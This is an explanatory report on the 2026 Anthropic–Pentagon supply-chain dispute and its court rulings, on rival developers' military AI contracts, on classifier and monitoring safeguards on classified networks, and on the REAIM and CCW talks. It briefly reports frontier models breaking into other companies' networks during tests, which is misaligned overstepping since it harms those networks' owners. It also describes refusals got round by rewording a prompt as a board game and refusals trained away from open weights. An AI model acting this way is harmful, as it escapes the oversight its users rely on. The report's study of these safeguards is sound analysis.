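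Yet the government also wanted Anthropic's next model. In April the company announced Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Judge Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. She saw this as further evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

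### What the record shows about Claude in operations

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press reports linked Claude to the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and to the war with Iran that began at the end of February.

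The court record also includes a disputed claim by Michael that an Anthropic executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in an operation. He said the executive made the comment to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. Judge Lin did not identify the operation or the executive. She noted that the government's record left it unclear whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or its morality. Michael did not cite anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

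The D.C. Circuit, which heard Anthropic's other case, gave the episode more weight. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, and thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would "perform as needed and intended". During an operation, a commander could take a supplier's question as a warning, even if the supplier later withdraws it and it seems harmless in hindsight.

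None of this shows how much Claude influenced any decision to use force. Summarising intercepted messages and ranking targets are both operational uses, but they carry very different risks. The Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence of frontier models in autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare appears to have concerned something the Pentagon might want to do later.

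### Other developers step in

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a message to his staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater". Google also made a deal for classified work, and in May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies. The Pentagon has since said it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

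So Anthropic's refusal mostly changed who supplied the Pentagon. A developer can keep its own model out of a use it considers unsafe, but it cannot prevent that use if a competitor will accept the work. The availability of competitors also weakens Hegseth's claim that Anthropic was seizing a veto over military operations, because the Pentagon can replace a supplier that refuses. Replacement takes time, however, and commanders may have to rely on the old model in the meantime.

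### Two laws with different words

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under one of them, section 4713 of the procurement code. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law, along with the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, before Judge Lin in San Francisco.

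| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology used by federal agencies |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
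| Court | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin held that Congress meant section 3252 to cover covert acts such as hacking, not a company's open insistence on a contract term. She held that a company does not become an adversary because officials find it arrogant or hard to trust. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that no less drastic measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's regulations called for its intelligence chief to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead.

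Section 4713 did not require the government to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found ample support for treating Claude as a risk covered by the law. Their main evidence was that Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles meant to give the model stable values, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

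Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the action and so did not reach the question of free speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). At the hearing in May, she said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Courthouse News reported that she thought Congress had written the law to deal with hostile nations and other bad actors.

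The words "otherwise manipulate" can support either side. On their own, they could cover any design choice that stops software from doing what its buyer wants, but coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously", they suggest something underhand. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements gave a different picture of the threats it had in mind. The objection has force, since almost every supplier decides what its product will refuse to do. But Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and a court has to give that change some effect.

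### Different views of the same facts

The wording does not account for the whole disagreement. The two courts also had different ideas of the danger.

In March Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Judge Lin answered that many software suppliers could try this, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and controls when to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In her view, Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and criticised the Pentagon in public.

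Judges Katsas and Rao worried more about Claude's unpredictability than about a plot by Anthropic. At the May hearing, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a black box (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Safety researchers would agree that nobody can fully predict a language model, and the wargame experiments support this. A commander has good reason to avoid a model that may refuse a lawful order.

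This reasoning is weaker as grounds for singling out one company, though, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. The government repeatedly cited the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but those came from the ordinary commercial Claude. If trained restrictions count as manipulation, the Pentagon could probably exclude any frontier developer whose refusals displeased it. The industry group CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

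### Was it punishment for speech?

Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy and that the government had harmed the company. They disagreed about why the government had done so.

Judge Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years without raising a supply chain concern. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless, and Lin found that it had not proved this.

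The appeals court put more weight on the order of events. In the passages that Reason reproduced, Katsas noted that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. Amodei published a long essay on AI-powered weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal was the cause. Hegseth's insults did not change that conclusion, because his post also complained at length about the lack of access.

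The timing doesn't show which account is right, because Amodei's refusal and his criticism came in the same statement, on 26 February. The answer depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had refused in private. Michael's friendly email of 4 March gives a little support to each side. An official who feared sabotage is unlikely to have been close to signing a contract, which supports Judge Lin's view that the stated reason was a pretext. But the email also suggests that the Pentagon's aim was to get the clause, as the majority believed.

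The breadth of the response counts against the government. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it or why defence contractors had to give it up in work unrelated to the military. Judge Lin was reviewing those broader measures. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, for which the contractual explanation is most plausible.

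The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had received a fair hearing. Judge Lin found no emergency that justified acting before the company could respond. She thought that, with notice, Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models. The D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion were enough. Section 4713 allows an agency to delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

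### Where the case stands

The rulings leave the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its vendor, and her ruling lets it end its contracts by lawful means. She struck down the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the orders of the agencies that had cut Anthropic off at the president's direction. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

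The two courts had also ruled differently on interim relief. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion before it. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

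On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it up. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also listed the case as ongoing in November.

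### Who should decide what a model is for

The Pentagon holds that elected governments should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a practice or refuse to fund it, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander would have to know which uses each supplier allowed for its model, and company lawyers would end up interpreting terms like "autonomous warfare" during a crisis. Those terms are hard to apply, as Tan's example of the drone swarm and the scattered tanks shows. People who like Anthropic's limits also might not accept those of a company whose politics they dislike.

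Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who supported the government in court, argued in terms of reliability in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He granted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor that becomes critical to a mission and then reserves control over lawful uses. This is a better argument than the sabotage theory because it does not depend on Anthropic having bad motives, since the armed forces may be unable to rely on even a sincere supplier.

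Anthropic holds that a developer may refuse uses for which it judges its model unfit. A lawful use can still be unsafe, since an armed force may have the legal right to automate an attack but choose a tool that does it badly. The developer has usually seen more of the model's failures than any customer, and an engineer who knows that a part will fail under a certain load is expected to say so. Language models that change their answer when a question is repeated are a poor basis for an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon also has an interest in interpreting the law in its own favor, and where surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, a promise to obey the law may do little to protect people.

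That argument supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare better than its limit on surveillance. By the safety engineer's standard of evidence for a stated use, the limit on autonomous warfare should lapse if tests showed that a model could do a defined task within an agreed failure rate. A contract could have named those tests. Such tests would not settle the dispute about surveillance, because a model that monitored Americans flawlessly would be more worrying than one that made mistakes. For that limit, Anthropic has to rely on the simpler claim that a company may decline work it thinks is wrong. Google did so in 2018, when it announced it would not renew its Project Maven contract.

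The two principles are compatible as long as either side can end the relationship. The government may decide to build autonomous weapons, but that does not entitle it to a particular company's help, and a company that withholds its help has no right to the government's business. The principles conflict when a model is already embedded in military systems and cannot be replaced quickly. Anthropic's offer to help with a transition partly addressed this problem. The Pentagon could reasonably have asked for more, such as a long notice period and a promise not to reinterpret the limits during an operation.

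Congress could remove some of the conflict by setting limits itself, as the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill attempts to do. Elected legislators would set the bill's rules on supervising autonomous weapons, and those rules would apply whichever company supplied the model.

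## What a developer can control on a classified network

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over two contractual limits that it had no technical means of enforcing. OpenAI instead accepted "all lawful purposes" in its contract and said that its own software and staff would keep the military from crossing certain lines. Both approaches run into difficulty because a developer learns very little about what happens on a classified network.

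### The layers, from training to contract terms

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and these refusals work even on an isolated network that the developers' employees cannot reach. But a model has only the prompt and any attached documents to go on, and these may not show whether an officer who asks it to pick out the most valuable vehicles in a set of images is writing a report or preparing an attack. Refusals can also depend on wording. Touchent found that models that would not discuss a nuclear strike answered once the prompt described a board game. Developers also cannot always correct a model remotely. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security agencies, was static once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic could change its behaviour only by training a complete replacement, which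 the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving.

A military customer may also want a model that refuses less. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the Pentagon released a contract document that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted that statement. OpenAI says it rejected the wording in a draft, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. The agreement for classified networks has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted its entire text. Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal rates" probably meant little or no safeguards. The phrase could also describe a model that answers nearly everything while separate filters stay in place, so the document is better evidence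 of what the Pentagon wanted than of what it received.

Those filters are usually classifiers, programs that rate each prompt or answer and can block it or raise an alarm. A developer that runs its own classifiers can update them without retraining the model. But violations are probably rare, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose a network handles a million prompts a day, ten of which cross a red line, and its classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other prompts. It would flag nine violations and about 10,000 innocent prompts, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. Blocking everything it flags would interrupt thousands of lawful tasks, perhaps during an operation. A less sensitive setting would miss more violations. Lawful and forbidden military requests also use much the same vocabulary, which makes them harder to tell apart.

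Monitoring records requests for later review without blocking or changing them. A log can show a pattern that no single prompt does, such as one office searching for hundreds of different people. The log helps the developer only if the developer is allowed to read it, and prompts on a classified network are often classified themselves.

Where a model runs affects who can operate its filters and logs. In a cloud deployment, the model stays in a data centre and every request travels there. An edge deployment puts a copy on a local device, such as a drone's computer, which can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. A model kept in the cloud is therefore unsuitable for a weapon that must fight without a connection, but it could still guide a drone that stays connected or choose targets before launch. Even in a cloud deployment, the developer may not be able to see how the model is used.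 The Pentagon used Claude through cloud providers and other partners, and Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts.

Employees with security clearances may notice things that software would miss, such as an office's plan to connect a model to a weapon. But they see mainly the projects they work on, and they cannot read every prompt. They are also there to help military projects succeed. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all provide for a two-way exchange of information with the Pentagon. Working on a project gives employees useful access, but it may make them reluctant to object to the project. Secrecy rules would also limit what they could tell colleagues without clearances.

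Contract terms can cover what the customer does with an answer after receiving it, which no filter can. But they work only if the developer learns of a breach, can prove it, and is willing to lose the business. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law, has pointed out that a contractor ordinarily cannot terminate a contract when the government breaks its terms, although OpenAI may have negotiated broader rights. Enforcement has become riskier since President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

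### Claude Gov and OpenAI's agreement compared

Judge Lin described Claude Gov's safeguards in her August ruling, drawing on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector work that the government did not rebut. OpenAI described its arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it published the day after the deal and updated on 2 March.

| Layer | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
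| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Model tailored to national security users | Safety-trained models, none with "guardrails off" |
| Filters | None that can intervene | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Monitoring | Risk scores for prompts, which Anthropic cannot read | Enough access, OpenAI says, to verify its red lines |
| Location | Partners' platforms; Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model | Cloud only, not on edge devices |
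| Staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers, with safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Contract | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | All lawful purposes, with conditions on weapons and surveillance |

Judge Lin called Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had set firm prohibitions but could not tell whether the Pentagon respected them. OpenAI complained that other developers had "relied primarily on usage policies", which was a fair description of Claude Gov.

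The comparison makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic look odd. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, though Anthropic could do neither. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers on a running system, so it has more of the power Michael feared. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI anyway, which suggests it cared more about the contract terms than technical access.

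An armed force has reason to worry about that access. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list five ways a supplier can shape military decisions without giving orders. The supplier can build restrictions into the model or the terms, change the model, threaten to withdraw it, or keep the customer from finding out why it refused something. The fifth way works more slowly, as staff get used to one product and adjust their expectations to its limits. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the filters, the logs and the final approval step, and treat commercial models as replaceable parts. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments. Their design would leave OpenAI with almost nothing to verify, because the state would hold every control that OpenAI relies on except the model's training.

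### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's published red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The contract language is narrower. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

Directive 3000.09, the main policy on the subject, requires human judgment rather than human control in this sense. Unless another rule requires a human controller, the clause forbids only what the Pentagon already forbids itself. Sam Altman summarised the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). An autonomous weapon can also meet that standard if a commander is responsible for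 it.

Under the agreement, an office that put OpenAI's model into a weapon without the tests the directive requires would break the contract as well as Pentagon policy. OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the government cannot loosen the limits by rewriting them. The published text supports this for testing, because it cites the January 2023 edition of the directive, but the weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date. The missing date matters because the president ordered a new edition of the directive by early September 2026, although the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

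On surveillance, the first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied even that limit to existing law. Altman soon admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", Axios reported. The 2 March amendment provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and also bars deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from companies.

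The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI did not publish any contract wording for this, and Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, told a questioner she was not obliged to share it, according to The Intercept. She had earlier told a colleague that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert intelligence gathering. Excluding that work is not the same as excluding the agencies, because the Defense Intelligence Agency does only some of its work under Title 50 (Fortune, 2026).

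Google extended its contract to classified networks in late April. The parties agreed that the system "should not" carry out mass surveillance at home, operate autonomous weapons or pick targets for them unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which cites The Information. OpenAI's published text does not mention target selection. But "should not" is weak wording for a contract, and Google has no right to veto lawful operations. It must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly criticised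 both concessions, Fortune (2026) reported.

xAI accepted "all lawful use" of Grok on classified systems in February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Little else about its terms is public.

### Three requests

The three invented cases below make the differences easier to judge. The table shows only how the contract terms apply to each case, not whether the developer would ever find out about it.

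| Request | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank targets for a commander to approve | Allowed | Allowed if lawful | Allowed with "appropriate" oversight | Allowed if lawful |
| Steer an armed drone swarm after launch | Forbidden | Allowed if Pentagon policy allows it | Should not happen without "appropriate" control | Allowed if lawful |
| Search bulk data on citizens | Forbidden | Forbidden if deliberate surveillance | Should not happen, perhaps unless supervised | Allowed if lawful |

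**Ranking targets.** An officer gives the model drone images and intercepted messages and asks it to rank 40 suspected missile launchers. A commander then approves or rejects each one as a target. The laws of war permit this if the commander takes the required precautions. Directive 3000.09 has little bearing here because the ranking software is not part of a weapon.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare does not apply when a person approves each attack, and the commander's approval also satisfies OpenAI's clause on decisions that require a human. Whether Google's terms permit this use depends on what counts as appropriate oversight. A commander who reviews the 40 launchers on the list in ten minutes spends 15 seconds on each, and none of the published terms sets a minimum review time. The main obstacle might be the model's training. The Intercept showed that the consumer version of ChatGPT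 declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so a military version would have to behave differently to do this job.

If a commander sends 30 armed drones to an area, and a model directs them as the enemy moves and chooses which vehicles to attack without human approval, the swarm is an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's directive. The Pentagon may use it if it passes review and the attack is lawful. Anthropic's terms would still forbid this use. OpenAI's contract apparently would not, although OpenAI insists that its filters and cloud-only deployment would prevent it. If OpenAI did block an approved swarm, the parties would have to settle whether "all lawful purposes" or OpenAI's control of its safety stack takes precedence. Tillipman raised this question in March, and the published excerpts of the contract do not answer it.

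Under Google's terms, the Pentagon could argue that any weapon that passes its reviews has appropriate human control. Google has more say over what it agrees to build. In February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

The Pentagon's classification of the weapon could determine whether a contract's clauses on autonomous weapons apply at all. If the commander had selected a particular tank formation, the swarm might count as semi-autonomous, and those clauses might not apply. Just Security raises a harder case, "agentic warfare", which is Scale AI's term for using AI systems that plan, test and carry out several steps of an operation. It is unclear where such a system would fit in the directive's categories.

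**Searching bulk data.** An analyst uploads location records from a million American phones, which the Pentagon bought from a data broker, and asks which phones were at a certain protest and where their owners live. The directive on weapons does not apply. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, notes that FISA, the law on foreign intelligence surveillance, does not define analysis of commercial data as surveillance. A search that most people would call mass surveillance may therefore be lawful.

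Anthropic's terms would forbid the search. OpenAI's original terms might have allowed it, but the amended ones seem to forbid it because they mention purchased data. Carson sees a possible loophole in the amended terms, because "tracking" and "monitoring" could mean repeated observation over time and not cover a single search. An analyst hunting for a foreign spy might also search the same million records and call the information about Americans incidental rather than intentional. In Google's clause, the words about appropriate human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would allow a supervised search. For xAI, the only limit is the law. The June memorandum adds little protection because, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, its ban covers only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

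### Can OpenAI verify its red lines?

OpenAI says its architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". To do that, it would have to receive every relevant prompt, recognise a violation in the text, and know what people did with the answer. OpenAI may well receive the prompts, since it runs the classifiers. Whether it can recognise a violation depends on the case. A rapid stream of sensor data going in and steering commands coming out would look suspicious, but a list of coordinates looks the same whether a commander studies it or a program sends it straight to a drone. A classifier might also detect a large file of Americans' locations, but it cannot determine whether the analyst intended surveillance.

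OpenAI replies that it does not rely on any one layer. It says that its staff are in the loop, that it can terminate the contract after a breach, and that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, which the agreement excludes. The edge deployment argument is its best, but it is overstated. Some autonomous weapons do need their software on board, for example Russia's V2U drone, which according to Ukrainian intelligence can find and attack targets without a radio link. But the Pentagon defines autonomy by what the operator does, regardless of where the computer is, so a drone with a reliable connection could be controlled by a model in the cloud and still be autonomous.

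OpenAI answers that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and does not plan any. This answer describes the Pentagon's intentions, which verification is supposed to check. It also doesn't specify what the Pentagon counts as mass surveillance.

Khlaaf objects to companies judging the risks of their own products, which she calls a conflict of interest. According to the AI Now Institute, she pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests, and she wants independent assessment instead. OpenAI has such a conflict here, because it could lose a large customer by reporting a violation. In its account of the agreement, OpenAI gives no error rates for its classifiers and does not explain which logs its cleared staff can read. It could reasonably say that such details would help users evade the filters. But it could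 still provide something close to the evidence Khlaaf asks for by letting a cleared outside auditor plant forbidden requests among ordinary ones and publish the share that the system caught.

Even if OpenAI detects a violation, it may not be free to act. The June memorandum bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a system that troops depend on unless the government approves first, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A new classifier that blocks a whole category of requests might count as such a change, in which case OpenAI would need its customer's approval before using it to stop violations.

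### When the customer runs the model itself

A developer gives up most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. The customer can copy the model onto its own computers, including one inside a drone, and the developer receives no prompts, runs no filters and cannot take the model back. The customer can also train away the model's refusals. A licence may still forbid some uses, but Meta's licence did not stop Chinese military researchers from adapting Llama. The developer's main choices come before release, when it decides what to train the model to do and whether to publish it.

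The Pentagon has begun to prepare for this option. Under the June memorandum, national security agencies are to adapt open-source models where appropriate, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*. DW reported that the companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May included Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI. Claude Gov already partly resembled this option, since Anthropic could neither monitor nor change the model once the Pentagon had it.

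With an open-weight model, all three requests would depend on the law and the Pentagon's own policies, much as they do under xAI's terms. The swarm would become more practical because the model could run on board. The Pentagon could also keep one version for as long as it liked, test it thoroughly, and stop worrying that a supplier might withdraw it.

The Pentagon would also have to build its own safeguards. It could start from Wei and Shu's design, in which no model output may trigger an attack directly, ambiguous cases go to more senior people, and the system records the model version, the prompts and every human intervention. Such safeguards could work better than a developer's because the Pentagon can trace a model's answer through to any strike that results. But the same department would write the rules, run the filters and judge its own compliance.

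## International rules in 2026: A Coruña and Geneva

Once an armed force runs a model on its own computers, the main limits left are the law and the force's own policies. Countries tried to add to those limits at two international meetings in 2026. In February, the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, produced a voluntary text covering every military use of AI, including decision support. In November, the parties to the CCW agreed in Geneva to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but could not agree on whether it would be legally binding. The United States did not endorse the A Coruña text and helped weaken the Geneva text.

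### What Pathways to Action asks for

The REAIM summit in A Coruña took place on 4 and 5 February, some months later than planned. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, was intended to put the principles of the Hague and Seoul summits into practice.

The document's passages on human responsibility add little to the 2023 Call to Action. They hold states and individuals, not machines, responsible for decisions made with AI, including failures to act. The new part is a paragraph on decision-support systems, which "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How closely a person should be involved depends on the operation, the task, what the system can do, and human factors such as training and fatigue, and the document sets no minimum.

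It is more specific about testing. It says armed forces should link each system to "defined use cases" for which testers have validated it, and write test requirements into their doctrine and procurement. Much the same approach appears in the Political Declaration and in Khlaaf's standard of evidence for a stated use. An army that had tested a language model for summarising reports would need new tests before using it to rank targets. Armed forces should also keep audit trails, report incidents, and consider using digital forensics to investigate what went wrong. Each government could appoint a Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent to coordinate this work.

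Some of the A Coruña document's language comes from AI safety. It lists loss of control among the risks, calls for armed forces to consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours", and warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, possibly as far as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. In 2023 governments had addressed frontier AI and military AI in separate declarations. The A Coruña text mentions both, but its only instruction to defence ministries on superintelligence is to anticipate it.

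The Call to Action had asked companies to share their policies on responsible use. The new document asks governments to support joint research with companies on interpretability and robustness, and to tell their national industries about the REAIM texts. It also invites companies to work on the design of human-machine interfaces. It does not address usage policies or what a developer may refuse to a military customer, although Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its contracts less than four weeks earlier.

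The A Coruña text no longer mentions nuclear weapons. The Seoul Blueprint had a sentence on human control of their use, and in September 2025 an expert commission attached to REAIM recommended a legally binding agreement on the subject. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains why nobody took up a binding agreement, but it explains less well why a non-binding sentence was dropped, since France and the United Kingdom had made the same promise in 2022. Perhaps the organisers hoped to win back China, which had stayed out in Seoul mainly because of that sentence, but China stayed out again.

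### Who endorsed it, and who stayed away

Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the document when the summit closed. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February. By July, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45, still well short of the 60 or more that backed the Seoul text.

The signatories include some countries with a direct interest in the subject, such as Ukraine, Türkiye, South Korea and Pakistan. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel did not sign. Neither did Poland or the three Baltic states, although Finland, which has a long border with Russia, did. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear being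 the only ones to accept them.

This was the first REAIM document that neither superpower endorsed. Their absence matters partly because of Brekelmans' dilemma, since a European defence ministry deciding how much testing to require will look at what the largest armed forces do. It also weakens the passages on industry, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, and the US government is best placed to raise the REAIM principles with them. Britain can talk to Google DeepMind in London, but it has no say in the Pentagon's contracts.

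Neither the United States nor China rejects all discussion of military AI. At the UN the previous October, the United States objected to global governance of AI. China told the CCW parties in September that it supported developing rules for emerging technologies within that convention, where it has a veto. RSIS argues that REAIM can continue without either country because middle powers started it, but the summit ended with no sign of who would host another.

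### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW has 128 parties and five protocols, each dealing with a kind of weapon or its remains. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons hope to add a sixth. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice lets any party block a decision. This frustrates the majority, but it is also why the main military powers take part.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group met for 30 days over three years, and its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round. The version dated 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives the fullest picture of what an agreement might contain. The text's definition covers any combination of weapons and "technological components" that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator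 taking part in those steps. The weapon still counts if an operator set the target's parameters, or if it only destroys objects.

The December draft would prohibit:

- using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with the laws of war for some other reason;
- using them when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as those laws require;
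- attacking civilians or civilian objects with them.

All other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide it, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly, for instance by learning during the operation, without a person's involvement. Somebody must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must disable itself. States should also test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and work against automation bias.

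Much of this repeats existing law, which already bans indiscriminate weapons, autonomous or not. The prohibition on unpredictable effects could add more, because it would bar armed forces from using a weapon if they could not show what it would do. The limits on time, area and targets would be the most practical addition, though the draft says only that states "should" apply them. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, wanted the draft to go further, with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

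### What the experts agreed in September

The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, after its last official day ran past midnight. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final report kept a definition, a requirement for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. It lost its references to design and development, ethics, and international law other than the laws of war, along with all mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

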